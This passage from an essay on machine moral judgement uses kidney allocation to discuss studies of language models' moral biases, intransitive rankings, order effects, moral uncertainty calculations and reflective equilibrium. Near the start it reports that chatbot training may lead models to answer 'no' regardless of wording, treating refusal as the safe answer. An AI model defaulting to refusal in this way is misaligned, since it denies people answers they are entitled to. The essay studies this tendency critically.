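They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, which is harder to defend. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and a third used everyday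 conflicts from an internet forum. The models showed both biases each time, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. If people reward a model for careful-sounding answers, it may learn that "no" is usually the safe answer, but the comparison doesn't establish that this caused the biases.

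All four models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. Huang (2026, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or favouring the position where "no" appears. Huang separated these causes by varying the question, the order of the options and the answer labels.

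He measured the pull of each factor on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that always answered "no" would score −1 on the ordinary yes-no test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first, though the data were incomplete. The word and its position accounted for nearly all of this. GPT-5.6-Luna's score of −0.08 suggested almost no bias, but when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of +0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed.

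Reasoning before answering brought Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, but it helped less with some other biases. Huang got steadier results by letting the models state a decision in their own words, which a second model classified. The models chose one course of action in 97.5% of their answers, and these decisions correlated well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course was. A model's moral judgement may therefore be steadier than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so a hospital that wants a model's opinion should probably let it answer in more than one word.

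A machine can give the same answer however the hospital phrases the question and still be inconsistent. It might favour Patient A over Patient B, B over a third patient, C, and C over A. No ranking of the patients could produce these choices, and whoever got the kidney, the machine would have favoured another patient. Choices that avoid such cycles are called transitive.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They used short descriptions of wrongs that violate seven moral principles, among them physical care, fairness and loyalty. In one set, a boy lays traps to kill stray cats, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. For each of the 21 pairs in a set, the model had to say which wrong was worse. There were six sets of decreasing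 severity, and each model saw every set in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 altogether.

Wasson and colleagues read the probability that a model gave to each answer directly from its output, and applied three tests:

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking, loose | For every pair, the wrong that the ranking treats as worse gets a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
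| Single ranking, strict | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random from several for each choice | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the loose test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6. A model that chose at random would almost never pass even the loose test, because only 5,040 (0.24%) of the more than two million possible patterns of choices between seven wrongs are transitive.

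But swapping which wrong appeared first changed the ranking, or how it failed, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of Grok's sets, the swap nearly reversed the whole ranking. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' moral choices could shift when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

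Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had ranked those two the same way. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings in the individual sets. A researcher who saw only the averages could easily conclude that these models had stable and rather human values.

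In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) offer a more charitable reading of inconsistent choices. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several rankings often explained the choices better than one ranking with random errors. The result of Wasson and colleagues' mixture test seems to conflict with this, but the two findings could both be right, because Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture could fit the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for noise and tested which explanation fitted better.

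Wasson and colleagues cite research finding that human moral judgements are transitive, which suggests that people do better than the models. The comparison is rough. Researchers have to estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated answers and allow for chance variation, so the models may have faced a stricter test. The models also had to answer immediately, without the reasoning that reduced some of the biases in Huang's study.

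Inconsistency is easier to catch in a machine than in a person. A hospital can give a model the same case several times, in a new session each time, with the order and wording varied, and ask a person to review any case where the answers differ. This test is harder to run on a committee member, because she can't forget the first version of the question before she hears the second.

### Consistent and wrong

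If the hospital removed every inconsistency in this way, the machine could still be wrong about everything. A transitive ranking stays transitive when reversed. A machine that ranked cruelty to animals as the worst of seven wrongs could pass the strict test, and so could one that ranked it as the least bad or put the seven in any other order. A program that gave every kidney to the patient whose surname came first in the alphabet would also never contradict itself.

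Requiring people to apply their principles to themselves excludes more views, but not all the bad ones. Hare thought that moral judgements commit people to judging similar cases alike. He worried about a fanatical Nazi whose monstrous view is consistent because he sincerely accepts that he too should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish.

Becoming more consistent can even make someone's moral views worse. Suppose a committee member thinks kidneys should go to the patients who can pay most, but makes an exception for a poor child. If a machine pointed out the conflict, she could resolve it by giving up the exception. Her views would then be consistent, but the child would not get the kidney.

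Inconsistency is evidence of error. Suppose a hospital asks a machine to choose between two patients in each of 100 pairs, presenting every pair in both orders, and the machine changes its choice in 30 of them. If every pair has exactly one right answer, at least 30 of the machine's 200 answers must be wrong. A machine that never changed its choice could still be wrong all 200 times.

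## Weighing considerations that conflict

A machine that never contradicts itself still has to decide how much eight extra years of life count against a longer wait. The medical records don't contain that weight, and logic can't supply it. Many philosophers think people weigh such things by judgement, and that nobody could write down a rule that would do the same. If they are right, a machine that worked from written rules would weigh them badly, however quickly it reasoned. But language models don't work from written rules, so the argument may not apply to them.

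### Why there may be no rule

W. D. Ross gave the classic account in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, distributing benefits justly, helping others and not harming them. A prima facie duty always counts in favour of an act, but other duties can outweigh it. If you have promised to meet a friend and could save the victims of an accident by stopping on the way, you ought to stop, even though the promise still counts against stopping. In the kidney case, the duty to help others favours Patient A, and the duty of justice may favour Patient B.

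Ross didn't rank the duties, because their order depends on the situation. Saving a life outweighs a promise to meet for coffee, but a solemn promise outweighs a small favour to a stranger. He thought people could be certain that each duty counts, but could have only a more or less probable opinion about what to do when they conflict.

Jonathan Dancy argues that the same consideration can count for a conclusion in one case and against it in another. If a wall looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the wall is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. A long wait normally strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney, but it might not if he waited only because he kept turning down good kidneys in the hope of a perfect one. Dancy's view, called moral particularism, is that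 good moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles.

The hospital could write that exception into its principle, so that waiting counts unless the patient chose to wait. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that principles of this kind are compatible with Dancy's point about reasons. That seems right, so the particularist also has to show that the list of exceptions can never be completed. McDowell makes roughly this claim in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). However carefully someone writes down her moral outlook as a set of rules, he thinks, there will be cases where applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of ethics. It is hard to prove because it covers every set of rules anyone might write, but it becomes more plausible when one tries to write a complete rule for allocating kidneys.

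If people don't weigh conflicting considerations by rules, they must learn to do it another way. Aristotle's answer is practical wisdom, the trained capacity to see and do what a particular situation calls for. He observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be excellent at geometry but don't seem to be practically wise. Practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people learn about through experience, and experience takes time.

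It isn't obvious what experience teaches about weighing, though, because there is no agreed way to score moral choices as there is in chess. A committee member who gives the kidney to A and later hears that B has died learns something about dialysis, and perhaps about grief, but she doesn't learn whether she weighed the two claims correctly. People therefore get much less feedback on their weighing than on their predictions, and a machine with more experience than any doctor would have the same problem.

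### Learning to weigh from examples

Uncodifiability is a serious objection to a machine that applies written rules, but a weaker one to a machine that learns from examples, because its designers needn't state any moral rule. Graff's worry that such a machine would generalise in the wrong way applies to weighing as well as to noticing. But people also learn to weigh from a limited number of examples. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this fact against particularism in 2000. They argued that if right actions had no pattern in common, nobody could learn from a few cases how to apply the word "right" to new ones. If a child can pick up such a pattern, a machine might too, even if neither can put it into words. McDowell could answer that only someone who shares the relevant human concerns can see the pattern.

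*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) objects that a machine can't be ethical because it can't depart from its algorithm, no matter how adaptable it is. A language model does follow an algorithm, in that a computer performs a fixed kind of arithmetic on whatever text it receives. But McDowell's claim is about rules that people could state and apply, such as "favour whoever gains more years, unless he chose to wait". The billions of numbers in a trained model are not such a rule, and no committee member could apply them to a patient. A brain may obey the laws of physics just as strictly, but that wouldn't show that a kind person decides what to do by applying rules of the kind McDowell means.

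So a machine could learn to weigh conflicting considerations as people do without a written set of ethical rules. But there are at least three reasons to doubt that this would make it good at weighing them.

People don't always weigh conflicting considerations the same way each time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that were repeated every time with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when one patient had a much stronger claim, but only 86–88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. In one of these, one patient would gain 25 years and had waited five, while the other would gain 20 and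 had waited seven. People's answers were less stable on the pairs they found difficult. A system that perfectly matched people's answers in one session would therefore contradict some of their answers in another.

This kind of instability could give the machine an advantage. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same weights every time. A machine could likewise learn a committee member's usual weights and apply them without her inconsistency. But Goldberg could check the formulas against the patients' actual diagnoses, and nobody has a list of correct kidney allocations to check a machine against. The machine would also keep the committee member's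 prejudices, because this method removes only random errors.

Another reason for doubt is that a system can match people's choices without using anything like their reasons. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,960 choices by 132 people about which patient should get a kidney, then tested the models on 1,320 further choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen3 14B, predicted 58% of the choices before this training and 77% after. A decision tree, a flowchart of a few yes-or-no questions about the patients' ages, drinking and dependants, predicted 78% without any information about what a child or a kidney is.

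The reasons for giving a consideration weight matter when circumstances change. Keswani and colleagues found that people who agreed that a kidney patient's waiting time was important did so for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of how urgently the patient needed a kidney, others counted the years of suffering on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in turn. Several thought the wait became important only at around five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. If a new treatment made dialysis painless and safe, people who care about suffering should give waiting less weight, but people who care about taking turns should not. A system that had learned only how much weight to give waiting, and not why, would have no basis for changing it.

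The third reason is that a machine that matches people perfectly is only as good as they are. If they give too little weight to older patients, the machine will too.

### Multiplying beliefs by values

Some philosophers hope to replace part of this judgement with calculation. The most influential proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill developed in 2014. It applies to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. She gives each theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly she believes it. Each theory assigns every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how much there is to be said for it. To score an option, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) sets out the same procedure for an AI system. In symbols, the score of an option *a* is

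EC(*a*) = C(T₁) × CW₁(*a*) + C(T₂) × CW₂(*a*) + …

where C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* on that theory.

Suppose a committee member has a credence of 0.6 that the decision should be based on life-years and 0.4 that it should be based on waiting time.

| Who gets the kidney | Life-years view | Waiting-time view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
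| Patient A | 20 | 0 | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 |
| Patient B | 12 | 10 | 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.2 |

Patient A wins by 0.8. But the waiting-time view implies only that B has the better claim, not that the claim is worth 10 rather than 15. Multiplying that view's numbers by 1.5 keeps its ranking the same but raises B's score to 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 15 = 13.2, so B wins. Any multiplier above 1.2 gives the same result.

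Multiplying the numbers would be as harmless as switching from kilograms to pounds if the two theories shared a unit, but they don't. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that a theory measured in millionths of a unit would get far too much influence over the total, and that utilitarianism and deontology may not be comparable. An AI system's outputs don't solve this problem, because a probability of 0.9 that an allocation is right measures the model's confidence, not how much is at stake.

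There are several remedies, and each has a cost.

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence, which requires no common scale. The member would choose A, and would do so even if he stood to gain only one day more than B and B had waited ten years longer, because the rule ignores how much is at stake on each view. The verdict also depends on how she counts theories. If she divided the life-years view into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the waiting-time view would have the highest credence, at 0.4, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

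Another remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. With only two patients, the theory with the higher credence again determines the result, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose a third patient, C, becomes eligible. He would gain 4 years and has waited no longer than A.

| Who gets the kidney | Life-years view, rescaled | Waiting-time view, rescaled | Expected choiceworthiness |
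|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Patient C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now B gets the kidney instead of A, even though nobody would give it to C, who has a weaker claim than B on both views. Some philosophers prefer to equalise the variance, or spread, of each theory's values, but with these patients that method also picks B when C is present and A when he is absent. The hospital could avoid this by rescaling over a large, fixed set of possible options, but someone would have to choose that set.

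*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests combining the theories that share a scale into one, then using a different method to settle conflicts between that combined theory and the rest. This limits the problem but doesn't help with the kidney case, where the two conflicting theories don't share a scale.

Even with a common scale, a theory with very low credence can determine the result. Suppose the member gives a credence of one in a thousand to a view on which passing over the longest-waiting patient is as bad as losing 10,000 years of life. That view alone adds 10 points to B's score, easily enough to overturn A's lead. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness for giving this much power to theories that hardly anyone believes. It proposes treating theories like people in a society and combining their evaluations with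 methods for aggregating welfare. Some of these methods can prevent an extreme theory from determining the result, but if that theory were true, they would ignore what mattered most. Many methods for aggregating welfare also need a common scale, so the problem of finding one can return.

The member could instead set the scale herself, by asking how many life-years she would give up to respect B's longer wait. If her answer is more than eight, she should favour B on that comparison. But to answer, she has to weigh life-years against waiting, which is the judgement the calculation was meant to replace. The calculation is still useful because it shows what her verdict depends on. A machine could show her that A wins only if the multiplier is below 1.2, and she might realise she isn't nearly sure enough of her weights to treat a lead of 0.8 as decisive.

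### How language models weigh kidney patients

Language models have learned from an enormous number of human judgements, so testing them can show what such learning produces. Hadi Hosseini of Pennsylvania State University led the study by Dickerson and colleagues. They presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Companies have since released much more capable models. The human answers came from three earlier studies, including *Indecision Modeling* and the one by Boerstler and colleagues.

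The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Each model judged every pair 60 times. Nearly all of them agreed with most people in favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker when nothing else differed. They agreed less about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour patients with fewer of them. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because one person who answered the same question 60 times would also be more consistent than a crowd. But a hospital that used a single model to allocate every kidney would replace a range of human opinions with one.

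The second experiment tested how the models combined several traits, using the eight patient profiles from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers ran each model 30 times and compared its choices with those of 289 people. The table shows how often each of two patients was chosen over the other seven.

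| Model | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 70, light drinker, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 72% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 68% |

People tended to give age more weight than drinking, though they might still choose the older patient if the younger one was both a heavy drinker and in worse health. Many of the models gave drinking the most weight. Dickerson and colleagues report that several models relied on a single trait almost regardless of the others, and compare this to the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker.

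This experiment alone can't establish that the models ignored the other traits, because each trait had only two values and the ages were 40 years apart. Suppose a model gave 10 points for being young, 4 for drinking little and 3 for good health. It would choose the younger patient every time, because 10 is more than 4 plus 3, even though it weighed all three traits. The first experiment suggests that some of the models did something like this. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the two models that relied most on drinking, but both chose a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day over a 90-year-old who didn't drink, in all 60 runs.

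Better evidence of poor weighing emerged when the researchers removed each model's memory of its earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same state of health, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B chose whoever appeared as Patient A. Nothing about the patients had changed, so these choices can't have come from a settled view of how much age and drinking matter.

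The researchers also used pairs of patients that had divided people in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models matched people closely when one patient was better in every respect, but often went against the majority on the controversial pairs. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours he could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. This suggests the models would favour Patient A more strongly than people do.

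It isn't clear that people weighed better here. The descriptions already stated how many years each patient would gain, and a good estimate would include the effect of obesity on survival. Someone who also marks a patient down for obesity may be counting the same fact twice, blaming him for his weight, or thinking of complications that the estimate leaves out. To find out who was right, researchers would have to examine the reasons behind the choices, because comparing the choices doesn't reveal them.

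### What a coin flip means

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. In the pilot study for *Indecision Modeling*, people who had this option took it in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. The language models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still much less than people. When the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", the models still rarely chose them.

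Whether this is a fault in the models depends on why people flip coins. They might fail to see that one patient has the stronger claim, think that neither claim is stronger, or not want to be responsible for the choice.

If one patient has the stronger claim, a coin flip gives the kidney to the wrong person half the time. On the life-years view, flipping between A and B yields 16 years on average, four fewer than choosing A. But if the member splits her credence as above, flipping scores 11.6, only slightly less than the 12 for choosing A. Flipping also gives both patients an equal chance. The philosopher John Broome argues that a lottery can be the fairest way to distribute something when people have equal or nearly equal claims to it. Someone unsure of her weights could reasonably accept a slightly lower expected score for the sake of fairness.

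Some people may flip a coin because they think the patients are on a par, so that neither has the stronger claim although their claims aren't exactly equal. *Indecision Modeling* gives limited support to this. Of the models it compared, one on which people flip when the claims are close together best fitted the choices of 29 of 106 participants. A model on which they flip when both patients have strong claims fitted best for 22. A model on which they flip unless one patient is better in every respect fitted best for nobody, so people were evidently willing to trade some considerations off against others.

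Many of those who flipped also seem to have leaned towards one patient. A separate group in the pilot study had to choose a patient, and 83% of their answers went to the more popular one. If everyone who wanted to flip had been evenly torn, the figure would have been about 77%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped chose the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they had no coin. In one example, the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who were offered a coin preferred to flip it. They could tell the patients apart, but may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who lives.

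Reluctance to take responsibility could explain the same behaviour. In a university announcement about the work of Dickerson and colleagues, Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to "accept agency". *Indecision Modeling* also raises this possibility, but neither study tests it directly. Researchers could ask people how strong each patient's claim is before offering them the coin. If someone rated A's claim as much stronger and flipped anyway, a wish to avoid responsibility would explain the choice more plausibly than parity. Flipping wouldn't really avoid responsibility, though, because a committee that chooses to flip a coin is deciding to give B an even chance.

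A machine that is more decisive than people isn't necessarily making a mistake. If patient A ought to get the kidney, it is right to choose A without hesitating. But the models that chose whichever patient was listed first were just as decisive, so their decisiveness is no evidence that they had identified the patient with the stronger claim.

Training a model on human coin flips doesn't fix this. Before training, the small models that Dickerson and colleagues studied never flipped a coin, and afterwards they flipped quite often. But more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

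## Testing and revising moral beliefs

A committee member who has chosen Patient A after weighing everything may then remember that she always tells patients the hospital respects the queue. If the two conflict, she has to revise something, but logic alone doesn't determine what. The dominant method in moral philosophy for deciding this is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles to each other until they fit. A machine could do much of this work faster than she can, but it is less clear whether the judgements that go into it, hers or the machine's, deserve much trust.

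### Rawls's method

John Rawls gave the standard account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, he starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the kidney case, the method might go like this:

1. The member writes down the judgements she is surest of. One is that Patient A should get the kidney. Another is that a patient who has waited ten years shouldn't lose out to a newcomer who would gain one month more.
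2. She looks for a principle that accounts for them. "Maximise life-years" fits the first judgement but conflicts with the second.
3. She revises whichever she is less willing to keep. She could give up her judgement about the newcomer, or amend the principle so that small gains don't outweigh a long wait.
4. She tries the result on new cases, and compares it with her other beliefs, such as how precisely doctors can estimate life-years.
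5. She repeats this until nothing needs to change.

Someone who only removes inconsistencies from her initial judgements reaches what Rawls calls a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she has to consider every principle she might plausibly adopt and all the relevant arguments for each. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever do this. A machine that has read most of moral philosophy would get further than a hospital committee, which may never have heard of most of the principles.

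Rawls also lets people discard judgements in which they have little confidence, which can make things worse. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels slightly drawn towards equality. If he discards that weak judgement at the start, he loses the one thing that might have led him to better views.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into rules that a computer can follow. Their model has a fixed list of sentences and fixed logical relations between them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A function scores every combination of the two, given the commitments she started with, C₀:

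Z(C, T | C₀) = w₁ × A(C, T) + w₂ × S(T) + w₃ × F(C | C₀)

A is account, or how well the theory's implications match her commitments. S is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply a lot. F is faithfulness to the starting commitments. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is the shortfall on that measure. For account, x is the theory's penalty points divided by the number of sentences. The theory gets 1 point for each commitment it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication she hasn't accepted. For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences they imply.

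The person picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example with four sentences. Someone starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley towards one person to save five, and nobody may push a man off a bridge to save five. The fourth sentence is the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third judgements and contradicts the second. The scores below use weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

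| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three judgements themselves | The original three | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| The principle | The original three | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The principle | Revised to match it | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The principle is better than a list of her judgements because it is simpler, even though it contradicts one of them. She then revises her commitments to fit it, and comes to believe that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

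Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey would reject that conclusion. The model reaches it partly because the four sentences don't include a better principle, such as one that forbids killing as a means but allows it as a side effect. With that principle on the list, she might have kept all three judgements. So a machine could help a lot just by suggesting principles she hasn't thought of.

The weights matter too. If they were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the list would beat the principle at the first step by 0.958 to 0.921. She would keep all three judgements, reject the principle and stop with a score of 0.963. The last row of the table would still score 0.994, but she couldn't reach it, because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time. So she could be in equilibrium even though another position scores higher by her own standard.

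This didn't happen often in Beisbart and colleagues' simulations. In an example with seven sentences, 95% of runs from 500 random starting points ended with the highest possible score. Of these, 75% were full equilibria, meaning that the theory also implied everything the person accepted and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random, the figures fell to 88% and 65%. But Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model and found that the results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they couldn't judge its performance in general.

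Real moral problems also involve far more judgements. Freivogel mentions one careful application of the method that involved more than a hundred sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each, which gives at least 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. No machine could check them all, so even a superintelligence would need shortcuts, and might get stuck in the same way as the person with three judgements.

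### Whether different people would agree

Rawls left open whether people with different starting points would reach the same equilibrium. Freivogel simulated pairs of agents that shared the same sentences and logical relations but began with different random commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) that equilibrium was the same for both agents.

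The process did bring agents closer together in a weaker sense. Two agents have compatible views if one could accept everything the other believes without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, although 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible.

Freivogel also tried every possible starting point in 30 random examples. In a typical one, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only to 22 different ones. This answers critics who say that the method lets people justify anything they already believe. But in all 30 examples, every sentence and its negation each belonged to at least one equilibrium, so although the method ruled out most combinations of beliefs, it didn't rule out any single belief.

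*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a more pessimistic result from a different model. Its agents meet cases one at a time, as people do with thought experiments. When an intuition conflicts with an agent's rule, the agent can change the rule, ignore the intuition or postpone judging the case. Ten agents that started with different rules ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents that started with the same rule often diverged too, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to change their rules in different ways. The model may exaggerate the divergence, because its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so an early accident can affect everything afterwards.

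An agent in either model can also reach different equilibria from the same starting point, depending on chance or the order of cases. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* adds that a real person might have no equilibrium, because her conclusions could keep changing as she revisits old arguments. A machine could help her find out by simulating her reflection many times with the arguments in different orders. A judgement she reached in every simulation would at least not depend on which argument she heard first.

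Unlike real people, the agents in these simulations don't talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities reach a shared equilibrium, it is in large part because their members talk. If everyone consults the same machine, people who began with opposite views might come to agree because it steered them all in one direction, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that they were right.

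### Arguments against human intuitions

Reflective equilibrium improves the fit between judgements, but it needs judgements to start with. Richard Brandt objected that being confident of a moral judgement is no reason to think it is credible, so a person could end up with only a coherent fiction. Debunking arguments go further and give people a reason to distrust the judgements, based on where they came from.

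In 2006 Sharon Street posed an evolutionary dilemma for moral realists. They can accept that it would be a coincidence if human moral attitudes matched the moral facts, or they can claim that evolution favoured people who could detect those facts. Street thinks the second option is bad science because there is a simpler explanation. People who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not it is a fact that they ought to care about them.

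The main reply is that the match between people's moral beliefs and the moral facts is no coincidence, even if evolution didn't select those beliefs for being true. David Enoch defends this by claiming that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution gave people attitudes that promote survival, so he concludes that those attitudes are roughly correct. Street objects that this assumes a moral claim in order to defend moral claims. Enoch can answer that people also have to rely on their senses to show that their senses are reliable.

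That answer is reasonable, but creatures with other moral beliefs could give it too. Charles Darwin remarked that if people had evolved under the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among these creatures could assume that killing brothers is good, and then note how fortunate it is that evolution made her kind think so. Street's argument is less of a problem for constructivists, who have no such coincidence to explain.

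Peter Singer's argument is narrower. In 2001 Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, than when they considered diverting a trolley. Singer thinks evolution gave people a strong reaction only to the push because their ancestors could kill each other by pushing for millions of years, while nobody could kill by flipping a switch until recently. He thinks the age of a way of killing makes no moral difference, and concludes that people shouldn't trust the reaction.

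Selim Berker replies that the brain scans contribute almost nothing to this argument. The argument's crucial premise is that the difference between the cases doesn't matter morally, and Singer gets that premise from moral reflection, not from neuroscience. Someone who thinks it matters whether you use a person's body to stop a trolley can accept all of Greene's findings. Evolution may also have influenced Singer's own belief that five deaths are worse than one.

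Order effects are a better reason to distrust moral judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers rated diverting a trolley as worse when they had just read about pushing someone off a footbridge. Nobody thinks that reading about the footbridge makes diverting the trolley worse, so this argument doesn't need a controversial moral premise, though it counts only against the judgements that shift.

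Defenders of reflective equilibrium say that the wide version can take all this into account. The committee member can treat Singer's argument as one more background theory and decide how far to trust her reaction to the push. Singer complains that a method that absorbs every criticism like this is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon partly agrees, but points out that the method does rule out declaring in advance that some class of judgements is beyond question or not worth considering. This seems right, though it also means that the method doesn't settle which debunking arguments the committee member should believe.

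### Intuitions learned from human text

A language model's agreement with a common human intuition may not be independent evidence for that intuition. Although the model did not evolve under pressure to survive, it learned what people say about pushing and killing from the people whose reactions Singer distrusts. Asking it to confirm the intuition can be like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

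Suppose a committee member is 60% confident that it is wrong to push the man, and a model then condemns the push. Human writing mostly condemns it, so the model would probably do so whether or not the push is wrong. If the model has a 95% chance of condemning the push either way, she should stay at 60%. If she instead consulted a judge who had an 80% chance of condemning the push if it is wrong and a 30% chance if it isn't, the judge's condemnation should raise her confidence to 80%.

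Models may also have faults of their own, such as the excessive tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues traced to chatbot training. We can make a debunking argument much like Street's about that training, because raters may reward answers that agree with what they already think, whatever the moral facts are.

Still, a model's judgements can sometimes be useful evidence. A committee mainly knows its own members' intuitions, while a model is trained on writing by people from many countries and centuries, including patients, who rarely sit on committees. The committee can use the model to learn that an intuition is local, or that people without medical training see the case differently. The training text also includes criticisms of common intuitions. Using a model this way helps correct errors peculiar to one group, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

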